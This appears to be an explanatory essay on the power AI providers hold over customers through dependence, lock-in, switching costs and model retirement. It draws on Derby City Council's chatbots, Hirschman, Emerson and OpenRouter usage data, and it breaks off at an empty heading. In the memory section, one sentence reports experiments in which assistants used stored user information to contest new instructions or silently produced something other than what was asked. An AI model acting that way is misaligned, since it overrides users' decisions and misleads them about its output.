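# Power of AI Providers over Information, Services and Local Decisions, and the Role of Exit Options

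## What it means to depend on an AI provider

Most people and organisations use artificial intelligence as a service. A company trains a model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, speech or predictions, and others use it through an app or other software that connects to it remotely. An AI provider is a company that runs or supplies such a model and can change or withdraw it. Customers depend on a provider when they need its service for something important and have few or poor alternatives. Social scientists distinguish two responses to an unsatisfactory provider, exit and voice. Exit means switching to another provider or doing without the service. Voice means trying to change what the provider does through complaints, negotiation, votes, appeals or law.

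Derby, a city of some 260,000 people in the English Midlands, relies on AI in much of its local government. In spring 2023 its council replaced the main switchboard with an AI assistant called Darcie, and a second assistant, Ali, began answering tenants of Derby Homes, which manages the council's housing. According to Derby City Council's *Council's digital helpers mark three years of success*, the two handled more than 3.2 million enquiries in three years. Darcie handled 54% of its cases without staff, and Ali 44%. Residents with harder questions can still speak to a person during office hours. Council employees use a third assistant, Perrie, to draft documents and simplify policies. All three assistants run on one platform from ICS.AI, a British company, which described the arrangement in *ICS.AI working with Derby City Council* (2026), a case study for CCIN, a network of co-operative councils.

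The council chose this arrangement knowingly. Haynes (2023), in *Transforming the Council using AI Technology*, asked councillors to approve a £7 million contract, with running costs of up to £1 million a year, and proposed a fixed price and phased payments that depended on results. Those terms give Derby some leverage over ICS.AI. Haynes wrote little about other options, describing Derby as a pioneer with "limited alternatives currently available in the market". But ICS.AI builds on services it does not control, so some of the terms that matter to a Derby tenant are set by companies with which the council never negotiated a model's design or lifespan.

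### The layers of supply

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the supply of AI into four layers. Chips are the bottom layer, followed by cloud computing, the rented data centres in which models run. The third layer, the model layer, includes the training data, the trained model and the means of reaching it. Some developers let anyone download a model, while others give customers access only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Applications are the top layer and the only one that most users see. At the time of the paper, for example, the ChatGPT application used a model named GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese firm TSMC made.

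Derby's chain looks similar, with one more link. Slides published by the Local Government Association show the council's own vocabulary and information in an upper layer of its system, with "ChatGPT (Azure OpenAI)" underneath. Microsoft confirms that Azure underpins the services.

New AI applications appear all the time, but a few large companies control the chips, chipmaking machines and cloud services they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates, now a few years old, that Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud, and Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) puts the top three providers' share of world capacity at roughly two-thirds.

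This is why a market full of AI products can depend on a few models. Training a leading model costs so much that most application developers rent one through an API, which leaves their products exposed to any change in it. Brookings reports that when OpenAI changed the access points for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several seemingly separate models may also depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so a customer who switches between them has changed less than it thinks. Darcie, Ali and Perrie have different names and users, but a fault or price rise far enough down the supply chain would affect all three.

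In *Bringing GPT-5 to the SMART* (2025), ICS.AI promises "no lock-in", meaning that a council can mix or replace models without changing its workflows and safeguards. If that holds in practice, Derby doesn't depend much on any one model, but it depends even more on the platform that lets it switch. The promise also comes from the company that sells that platform.

### Formal authority and practical control

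Haynes assured councillors that the new systems would remain "under the control of the Council", with a human in the loop. Those assurances concern the right to decide, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls formal authority. The paper distinguishes it from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, an agent investigates the options and recommends one to a principal, who holds the right to decide. The principal can overrule any recommendation, but she will do so only if she knows enough to pick something better. Otherwise, her best course is to approve it.

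The algebra is short. With probability *E* the principal informs herself and picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. With probability 1 − *E* she does not, and if the agent has found out what he needs (probability *e*), she accepts his favourite, worth α*B* to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before she subtracts the cost of her own enquiries, she can expect

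*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose officers have time to examine one case in five properly, and an AI system produces a usable recommendation in nine cases out of ten. The recommendation then determines the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although officers still have the right to refuse it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that lower *E*, and a council that buys AI because money is short and demand is rising is likely to face both. The harm depends on α. If the system recommends nearly what a well-informed officer would have chosen, the council loses little and saves a lot of time.

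The model describes a boss and a subordinate, and it fits a council and its software provider only up to a point. Some decisions belong to the provider outright, so it can remove options from the council in a way that a subordinate cannot. Under its published rules, Microsoft schedules most AI models for retirement 18 months after launch, gives at least 60 days' notice and allows no extensions, though a security or compliance problem can shorten the notice. On 31 March 2026 it retired two versions of GPT-4o, a model from the family that powered Darcie's 2025 upgrade, and automatically moved customers on standard terms to GPT-5.1. Customers who reserve capacity have to make the move themselves. Derby had reserved capacity for 12 months to get a stable price and guaranteed supply. Such a reservation covers how much computing the council gets and what it pays, but Microsoft still decides when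 to retire the model.

A provider therefore has practical control over a customer, because its system shapes what the customer sees and its terms set what the customer can do. This control is not sinister in itself, and electricity users live with something similar. Marciniak, who describes it as private governance, considers it dangerous when four conditions hold together: the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody affected can get an effective review. Derby plainly meets the first condition. To guard against the last two, the council has audit records and an ethics board with an independent chair, though the board can bind only the council, not Microsoft.

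### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines what customers can do when a provider serves them badly. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or complain, which he calls voice. Exit disciplines an organisation by reducing its revenue, which shows managers that something is wrong, but not what. Customers who complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes time and effort and works only if someone has a reason to listen. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps customers from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work, but it can also keep them from complaining.

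Exit depends on people noticing a decline. Hirschman thought an organisation did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns it of the decline, and inert customers, whose continued custom gives it the time and money to recover. With AI, that warning may come late. When Darcie answers a question without staff, no employee need see the exchange, and the statistics don't distinguish a resident who accepts a wrong answer about council tax from one who got a right answer. Derby reports that 77% of feedback on Darcie's web service is positive, but this covers only people who chose to respond, and they can judge tone and speed more easily than accuracy.

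Hirschman's less obvious point was that exit can damage voice. He had tried to explain why the Nigerian railways performed so badly despite competition from lorries. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells it, competition was part of the trouble because the businesses with the most freight to move, and the most reason to complain, switched to lorries. The railways were publicly funded, so their managers hardly felt the loss, and they no longer had to face their angriest customers. State schools can decline in the same way when the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools. In a passage quoted by the Washington Monthly, Hirschman suggested that a "lazy monopoly" may have an interest in letting its most uncomfortable critics go.

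Something similar could happen among an AI provider's customers. A large bank can afford engineers to test a model, lawyers to argue over a contract and, as a last resort, computers to run its own model, while a small district council has none of these. The council benefits, without knowing it, when the bank presses the provider for better terms or service, and it loses that benefit if the bank leaves.

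The parallel has limits. AI providers depend on their customers' money more than a subsidised railway does, so losing a bank as a customer would hurt them. Captive customers also complain more than one might expect. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to large American airlines. The number of tweets rose when service got worse. Exit can also encourage voice. In East Germany in 1989, as Hirschman later acknowledged, the growing number of people leaving the country drove those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

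A Derby resident complains through the council, whereas an airline passenger complains to the company that sold the ticket. Slater (2026), in *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs*, reported that council leaders were warned at a budget scrutiny meeting that AI was "not the answer" to everything. Councillors can act on such a warning by changing what the council buys. If the fault lies in the model, the complaint has to pass from the council to ICS.AI and then to Microsoft or OpenAI, carrying less weight at each step.

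### Power as the other side's dependence

Looking back on the book, Hirschman observed that he had taken exit to be "generally costless, except when loyalty is present". For customers of AI it often has a price in money, time, data and retrained staff, known as switching costs. The sociologist Richard Emerson had already supplied a theory with room for such costs. For Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, power is a property of a relation between two parties, and it makes no sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. He wrote the idea as an equation:

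*P*ab = *D*ba

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B wants what A can provide, and decreases as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere, taking into account the expense and effort of getting it there.

Both quantities have changed in Derby. The council needs Darcie more as it handles more enquiries. The council's chief executive told the same scrutiny meeting that AI had allowed it to remove 100 vacant posts from the budget. That saved money without redundancies, but it also made doing without AI a worse alternative than in 2022, because the council would now have to fund those posts and recruit people to fill them.

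Providers also depend on their customers, but how much varies by layer. ICS.AI needs Derby's goodwill because it presents the council to other councils as a blueprint. Microsoft would scarcely notice if Derby left. The same customer can therefore be on fairly even terms with one provider and have almost no power over another further down the same chain.

Emerson held that unbalanced relations are unstable, and he derived four ways they can move back towards balance. The weaker party can want the stronger party's service less, as a council does when it keeps enough telephone staff to manage without a chatbot. It can develop other sources of the service. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, as Derby has done, perhaps unintentionally, by becoming a showcase. Weaker parties can also combine so that the stronger one has nowhere else to go, as councils would if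 they bargained jointly with a supplier. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts its values until compliance stops hurting. A council that rewrites its procedures to suit the software will find the next change easier to bear but will remain just as dependent.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if it tried. This makes the theory awkward to test, because power becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to give. Years of good service therefore prove little about whether a provider's power is great or small. Any claim about its power has to rest on evidence about the alternatives and what switching to them would require.

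### The size of the market and its customers

The number of providers is a first piece of such evidence. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together held almost 90% of the $37 billion market for enterprise customers at the end of 2025. The shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, the market leader in its ranking. They are also a year old, and the market leader had changed within the two years before. They cover business customers and don't measure how many people use each company's chatbot at home. A separate estimate by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, which Brookings cited in January 2026, is that closed models, which customers cannot download, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

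The high market shares show that a customer who wants a leading closed model has about three providers to choose from, but not that customers are stuck with the one they chose. Brookings describes the leading models as close to interchangeable and notes that a developer who loses access to one company's model can go to another company.

Dependence on an AI provider matters more for some customers than for others. A person can usually open an account elsewhere in minutes, but one person's complaint carries little weight. A firm has more to spend and can bargain, but its provider may also be its rival. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off a start-up that had built a coding app on its models, when OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. A public body such as Derby's council signs contracts on behalf of residents who had no choice and cannot pay their council tax to another city instead.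 A country can legislate, a form of voice the others lack, but the companies it most needs to bind may have their chips, data centres and headquarters under another state's law.

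## How switching costs become power over customers

Switching costs add to the dependence that Emerson described, and economists have studied how sellers can use them. Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) survey of the research, *Coordination and Lock-In*, traces these costs to investments that a buyer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for another, such as equipment and staff training. Part of the cost can be psychological, because people tend to grow fonder of a product once they have chosen it.

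### How much a provider can take

Suppose a council expects to need an AI service for *T* years and values it at *v* a year. Its present provider, A, charges *p*A a year. A rival, B, charges *p*B, and moving from A to B would cost *S*, once. The council does at least as well by staying if

(*v* − *p*A)*T* ≥ (*v* − *p*B)*T* − *S*.

When the two services are equally good, *v* drops out, leaving

*p*A ≤ *p*B + *S*/*T*.

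If moving to B costs £60,000, B charges £100,000 a year and the council plans three years ahead, then *S*/*T* is £20,000 a year and A can charge up to £120,000 a year. At that price, staying with A for three years costs £360,000, the same as paying B £300,000 plus £60,000 for the move. If B's service were also worth £15,000 a year more to the council than A's, A could charge only £5,000 a year more than B. A locked-in customer will therefore still leave if a rival is good enough or cheap enough.

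A can take its £20,000 by lowering quality instead of raising its price. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers can exploit locked-in customers just as well either way. For an AI service, lower quality could mean slower replies, worse answers or shorter notice of changes. The fixed price that Haynes proposed for Derby guards only against a higher price. The survey also cites an argument that a partial contract can be worse than none: a seller that cannot raise its price may cut quality, and the buyer may lose more from the cut than the seller saves.

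The *S* in the condition is the extra cost of leaving compared with staying, so leaving is cheapest when the customer faces a forced upgrade. When Microsoft retires a model, for example, its customers have to adapt to the replacement. If that takes £40,000 of work and moving to a rival takes £60,000, leaving costs only £20,000 more than staying, and A's room shrinks to less than £7,000 a year.

Switching costs set an upper limit on what a provider can charge, but the actual price may be lower. A provider seldom knows what leaving would cost each customer, and if it charges everyone the same price, a high price will drive away those who can move easily.

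### When customers can only leave together

The cost of leaving can also depend on what other customers do. Suppose ten public agencies exchange case records in a format that only A's system handles well. An agency that leaves alone pays 60 (in thousands of pounds, as before) because it has to convert its own files and translate everything it exchanges with the other nine. If all ten leave together, they don't need to translate, and each pays 15. A charges 10 a year more than B, so leaving would save each agency 30 in charges over three years.

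| | Saving over three years | Cost of moving | Result for each agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency leaves alone | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| All ten leave together | 30 | 15 | +15 |

The ten agencies would gain 150 in total if they all left. But an agency that expects the others to stay would lose by leaving, so all ten may stay, each for a good reason. A few agencies leaving first wouldn't help much. If the cost fell by 5 with each additional agency that left, seven agencies leaving together would only break even, and eight would have to leave for any of them to gain.

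A can sustain a premium of 60/3 = 20 a year against a single agency, but only 15/3 = 5 against ten that could credibly leave as a group. It can keep its actual premium of 10 only because the agencies cannot act together. This is a numerical example of Emerson's point that weaker parties gain power by combining.

The obvious remedy is for the agencies to talk to each other, which sometimes works. Farrell and Klemperer describe how American makers of car parts agreed on common sizes in the early twentieth century. Any of them could have copied a rival's specifications earlier, but apparently it wasn't worthwhile to do so alone. By contrast, fax technology existed in 1843, but incompatible systems held it back until the industry settled on a standard in the late 1970s. Buyers could also sign contracts that commit each of them to move only if the rest do. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects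 and Switching Costs*, considers such contracts possible in theory but uncommon in practice, and adds that agreeing on a standard can be very slow when the parties want different ones. An agency that renewed with A last month will also be in less of a hurry to switch than one whose contract ends in the spring.

### Invest, then harvest

If locked-in customers are worth money, sellers will pay to get them. In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey, two identical sellers compete for one buyer over two periods, and neither can promise a future price. Suppose the service costs 100 a year to supply and switching costs the buyer 60. In the second year, the seller that won the buyer can charge just under 160, because the rival's best offer is 100 and the buyer would have to spend another 60 to switch. Both sellers expect this, so they bid the first-year price down to 40. The buyer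 pays 200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

Economists describe the low price as investing in customers and the high price as harvesting them. A firm that has to charge old and new customers the same price does some of each. Klemperer analysed that balance in a 1995 article, and other economists built on it to explain why, in recessions, the American supermarket chains most short of cash raised their prices relative to the others. Those chains took more money from existing customers at the expense of future sales. An AI provider whose investors lost patience would have the same reason to raise prices early.

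Harvesting, or charging locked-in customers high prices, doesn't necessarily make a dominant firm more dominant. In the model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Klemperer calls this complacency the "fat-cat" effect. The large firm's high price lets newcomers undercut it, so its market share tends to shrink. A council buying its first chatbot would benefit from this, but one that has already built its services around the incumbent would not, because small rivals can survive by selling to new buyers without ever making it an offer good enough to cover the cost of switching. The effect can also reverse if the larger firm has much lower costs, which is a real possibility because training a leading model is so expensive.

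### Who gets the discount

The two-year example shows the economists' best reply to fears about lock-in. If sellers compete hard enough for new customers, their initial discounts equal the extra they later charge, so switching costs change when a customer pays but not the total.

Economists disagree about how close real markets come to this. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) studies two firms in a market where new buyers keep arriving and old ones keep leaving, and finds that switching costs raise both prices and profits. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dube, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) finds that prices may fall instead. *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* (Cabral, 2008) argues that this result is fairly general when the costs are low. Rhodes (2013) derives a condition under which long-run prices can rise or fall, and concludes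 that increases are more likely in the short run.

Until 1 May 1993, an American business that changed its telephone company had to give up its toll-free number. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that prices fell once businesses could keep their numbers, which suggests that switching costs had kept prices up. AI has had no similarly clean natural test, and in theory small and large switching costs affect prices differently.

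The reply also assumes that sellers can return their future profits to customers through better deals at the start. A chatbot that is already free can hardly get cheaper, and a very generous introductory offer attracts people who leave when it ends. Firms may instead spend those future profits on competing through advertising, which doesn't benefit the customers the profits will come from.

Even full repayment may go to the wrong people. Suppose A gives a council £60,000 off at the start, then recovers it at £20,000 a year by letting the service to tenants get worse. The council breaks even, but tenants wait longer for repairs and benefit from the discount only if the council spent it on something they use. Someone who moves in two years later may miss even that benefit. Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge in general terms that early bargains go to the buyers whose choice decided the matter,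 which raises questions of fairness unless those same buyers pay later. With public services, the later losses often fall on other people. Competition for contracts can therefore protect the council's budget reasonably well and still do little for the people affected, who have no contract to cancel.

### What an AI customer would have to replace

The switching cost *S* doesn't appear on an invoice, so economists usually infer it from what buyers do. Farrell and Klemperer report estimates of about 4% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers and $3.43 for American households changing breakfast cereal, which is more than the price of any of the cereals. In a case closer to AI, one study in their survey found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to go back to their existing vendor, even after the study accounted for other reasons to choose it. It is harder to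 estimate the costs of leaving an AI provider than to list them.

Prompts, the written instructions that developers give a model, come first because every application has them. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how the makers of a business search tool called Tursio coped with new models, quotes a warning in OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 that prompts written for other models might not work straight away, because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and guessed less at unstated rules. Simpler prompts transfer more easily. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut down the worked examples in prompts for six open-weight models, then tested each shortened prompt on the other five. Most transferred, and those made with Google's gemma-2-9b averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other models, though very short prompts often lost something that other models needed. A prompt with a few clear examples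 therefore adds little to *S*, but one with several years of small corrections for a particular model may add much more.

An assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions needs tool definitions, which specify the operations it can use, such as looking up a tenancy or booking a repair, and permission to use them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists this setup among the main switching costs that protect American AI companies, because customers have built coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex into the systems that test and release their software. Providers can raise these costs by bundling. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that a model supplied with its own developer tools can lock in the firms that build on it, and that applications shaped around one model's quirks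 may be costly to "transplant".

Someone then has to check that the new arrangement works. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes model changes in a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in several languages and six regions, mostly to help call-centre staff. Its developers had to maintain answer quality for dozens of corporate clients without making the system slow or much more expensive, and not every model was available in every region. They built a testing framework to make such moves faster and cheaper. Much of this work can be reused, so a customer's second move should cost less than its first.

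Tuning can tie a customer to a model more tightly than prompts do. A customer that tunes a closed model normally cannot take the result away, because it cannot download the model. Even if it could, the tuned parts may not work with a different model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) deals with "soft prompts", lists of numbers, learned separately for each user, that steer a model towards that person's tastes. The numbers have meaning only inside the model that produced them. Converting them for a new model is possible but takes engineering work. The paper trains a small adapter to do this, using a selected group of users to reduce the computation needed.

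Customers who switch also leave behind stored state, such as conversation histories, uploaded files and half-finished tasks, and their staff have to learn which questions the new system handles badly. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish these learning costs from transaction costs because people who have learned two systems can go back to the first without relearning it. A council that keeps some staff in practice with a second provider lowers *S* for the rest of the organisation.

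*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by moving more of their work to open models. Their failure to do so suggests that switching costs (*S*) are substantial, but the figure also includes what users willingly pay for a more reliable service. These costs don't stop everyone from switching, and one start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

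### Memory as a reason to stay

Most of these costs come from work that a customer has done, but an AI assistant's memory builds up without any such work. Several assistants now keep notes on their users and use them in later conversations, so they become more useful the longer someone stays. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this the strongest lock-in mechanism yet created, ahead of business software, because it captures personal and strategic knowledge as well as records. The paper argues for this ranking but doesn't measure it.

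Memory increases *S*, the cost of leaving in the earlier condition. If *S* starts at £60,000 and grows by £15,000 with each year of use, it reaches £105,000 after three years. The provider's room over the next three years is then £35,000 a year, up from £20,000 a year over the first three.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, give the fullest account of how memory might turn into power. They start by observing that people forget. Two friends, or a shopkeeper and a regular customer, both lose most of the details of their dealings, which makes it easier to forgive, change and start afresh. An AI company can keep the whole record, search it, and connect what a user said about money in March with a question about health in October. Dorri and Zwick call this imbalance memory power asymmetry, and it exists even if the company never abuses it.

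Dorri and Zwick then describe four ways in which the imbalance can become power. The company can choose which past episodes to bring up. It can settle disputes about what happened, since it has the transcript and the user has only a recollection. It can learn the user's weak points. The fourth way is through dependence, and here they draw directly on Emerson. A user who relies on an assistant to remember commitments and preferences gets out of the habit of remembering them, while the assistant doesn't rely on the user's memory at all. Dorri and Zwick expect this dependence to be strongest when the user cannot take the history elsewhere, when one assistant covers many parts of life, and when the user comes to believe they cannot cope without it. They predict that assistants' memory will raise switching costs and concentrate the market, though less so where users have strong rights to transfer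 their data.

The paper has no measurements to support these predictions. Other research supports one of its premises, that users have little control over the record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) concluded that ChatGPT, much more than its users, determines what goes into its memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT logs, found that the system had stored more than 95% of memories without an explicit instruction. It also reports that in September 2026 OpenAI replaced the default list of entries with a summary, which makes individual memories harder to inspect. The same paper describes Anthropic's Claude as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves, so one-sided memory is a design choice.

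It is less clear whether people stay because of an assistant's memory. They could tell a new assistant much of what the old one knows, such as their job, diet or preferred tone, in a few minutes. A long memory can also be a nuisance. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) found in experiments that assistants sometimes used stored information about a user to contest a new instruction, or produced something other than what the user had asked for without saying so. Someone who has changed jobs or recovered from an illness might welcome an assistant without the old record. Memory probably discourages switching most when the record is long, private and hard to reconstruct, as with years of conversations about a medical condition.

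### Agents that do the moving

AI may also make it much cheaper to leave. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that customers have stayed with banks, payroll systems and customer databases mainly because moving is a hassle, made up of tasks with a clear test of success, such as whether the data arrived or the payment went through. An AI agent can match the old records to the new system, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. As this work gets cheaper, the labour cost in *S* falls. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) makes a similar case for agents that write the code connecting one service to another, and expects organisations with small IT departments, including local administrations, to benefit especially. *The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further and predicts that firms will be able to switch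 between specialised AI agents instantly, though its model has not yet been tested against data.

If these arguments are right, the remaining cost is mostly that of coordination, which agents reduce less easily. When all ten agencies leave together, each pays 15 for the work of migration. If AI agents cut that to 3, each agency gains 27 from leaving together instead of 15. But an agency that leaves alone still pays another 45 for being incompatible with its partners, so it loses 18, and all ten may stay as before. The outcome changes only if agents can also bring that 45 below 27 by translating between the two formats. An agency could then gain by leaving alone. This seems quite likely for file formats, but less likely where a court or a bank accepts records only from the old system.

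Catalini and colleagues identify two further switching costs that may last: context the customer cannot export and the work of checking for errors where mistakes are expensive. In payroll, their example, agents can make the transfer easy, but the old provider still has a record of correct tax filings and accepts liability for them. Checking may be harder still when the customer is replacing an AI model. An agent can put ten thousand old questions to Darcie's replacement in an afternoon, but someone at the council must decide which new answers about housing benefit are acceptable. Using another model to judge them saves time, but the two models can miss the same errors.

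The old provider may not cooperate either. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to obstruct customers' agents with usage limits and terms of service, and think much will depend on whether the law treats an agent as the user or as an intruder. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that coding agents' abilities and the amount of new public software both rose sharply from early 2025, but that the signs of customers leaving their software suppliers are mixed so far.

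## How often customers of AI models switch

The best records of customers moving between AI models come from OpenRouter, a company whose gateway gives developers access to several hundred models through one account and one API. A developer who wants to use Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek would normally open an account with each provider and write software for each API. With OpenRouter, the developer can switch models by changing a name in a line of code. OpenRouter charges each model's listed price, plus a fee of about 5.5% on the credit customers buy. It also publishes how many tokens each model handles. Tokens are words or parts of words, and providers use them to measure and bill usage.

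OpenRouter's customers are the most able to leave a provider, because they pay as they go and use a service designed to make switching easy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. The data do not cover large enterprises with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that the platform carries about 2% of the world's tokens. If these customers hesitate to switch, others probably hesitate more, but if they switch readily, that reveals little about other customers, such as a council with a five-year-old chatbot.

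### What happens when prices rise

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) uses 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, from August 2025 to February 2026, covering 154.5 trillion tokens. Individual models hardly changed price, so there was almost no way to measure how customers respond to price changes. Lisk therefore grouped 53 models into 20 products by provider and tier, so that one company's flagship models count as one product and its cheapest models as another. A product's average price changes more than a single model's price, but partly because customers shift between the models within the product.

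The main estimate of own-price elasticity is −0.78, meaning that a product's use falls by about 0.78% when its price rises by 1%. A provider that raised its price by 10% would lose about 7% of its use and still take in about 2% more money. But OpenRouter's records don't show customers who go elsewhere, so Lisk had to assume a size for the whole market. The main estimate assumes that the market is twice as large as the usage on OpenRouter. If it is only one and a half times as large, the elasticity is −1.10, and the same price rise would reduce the provider's use by about 10% and slightly reduce its revenue. If it is three times as large, the model breaks down. The elasticity is therefore somewhere near the point at which raising prices stops increasing revenue, but the data don't show which side of that point it is on.

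Two other estimates are similar. Zhang and colleagues estimate about −0.7 for a typical model version, but warn that this may understate how much customers care about price, because expensive models may have advantages that their data don't capture. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open-weight model and finds an elasticity of −1.11. That is a surprisingly weak response to price for an identical model, even though hosts differ in speed and reliability. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software can choose a host automatically, partly by price.

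Lisk's firmer result is that customers substitute mainly between products in the same group (open or closed). When a product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3%, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. Substitution is about 15 times stronger within a group than between groups, with a margin of error from 10 to 49. On these estimates, a developer who finds Claude too expensive is much more likely to turn to Gemini than to DeepSeek. A provider of closed models could then face competition mainly from the few other companies that sell them.

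The technical work of moving can't explain much of this divide, because on OpenRouter it is nearly the same in either direction. Trust in the provider, privacy worries and differences in quality that benchmarks miss are more likely reasons. Lisk suggests that customers respond weakly to price because providers may be charging less than they could in order to attract users and build lock-in, but the study doesn't test this explanation. Such pricing would be the investment stage that economists describe.

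### Several models, but one favourite

Customers that use two or more providers at the same time, which is called multihoming, have already tried an alternative if they want to leave one. Borri and colleagues found in anonymised records of millions of OpenRouter accounts from January 2024 to April 2026 that 70% of accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish accounts that tried a second provider once from those that divide their work evenly.

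Demirer and colleagues studied how customers divide their work among models using records from Microsoft Azure, whose customers probably include more established firms. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to one model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others.

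The Azure figures could be too high or too low as a measure of multihoming. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so many firms that used two models probably got both from OpenAI. But a firm that also bought Claude directly from Anthropic would appear to use only OpenAI. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

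A customer that already uses a second provider, even for only 5% of its work, can leave the first more easily, but usage records cannot show whether the second provider's model could handle the other 95%.

### The swing to open-weight models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that closed models account for about 80% of usage, a figure Brookings cited in January 2026. They counted tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. Some customers paid for a closed model even though a cheaper open model scored better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, brand loyalty, poor information and distrust of foreign models as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects.

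Within a year, closed models had lost their majority. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. These figures cover only four American companies, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 80%, which covers every closed model. A more comparable figure comes from a June 2026 blog post by the venture investor Tunguz, who put all closed models at 30.9% of the tokens from named models.

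| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | All closed models | About 80% |
| *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* | One week, January 2026 | Closed models of four US companies | 62% |
| Tunguz | June 2026 | All closed models, among named models | 30.9% |
| *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* | One week, July 2026 | Closed models of four US companies | 23% |

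Counts of open models' share of tokens disagree even for 2025. Nagle and Yue found a share between 15% and 30% from May to September, whereas Demirer and colleagues report a peak of 45% in August and a return to 25% by December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about a third by late 2025. Staff at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenRouter, wrote the study, which is based on 100 trillion tokens. It attributes much of the growth to Chinese developers, whose open models went from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Because the counts disagree, small changes in these shares mean little, but the differences between counts are too small to explain a fall in the closed share from about 80% to 31%.

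Between January and July 2026, weekly use of the four American companies' closed models nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens. Their share fell because total use of OpenRouter grew much faster, from 7.5 to 58 trillion, and they received only about 17% of the increase. Some customers moved existing work, as Lindy did, but most of the fall came from new work that went to other models.

Spending probably shifted less than token use did. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, their 31% of tokens would bring in nearly three-quarters of the revenue.

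Lisk's finding that customers rarely cross between open and closed models is compatible with this swing. The study's data end in February 2026, before most of the swing happened, and measure responses to modest price changes among the models then available. Strong new open models can attract customers who would not switch for a 10% price difference. Still, a closed provider that relied on Lisk's ratio in early 2026 would have underestimated how many customers it would lose to open models that summer.

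### How quickly old versions lose their place

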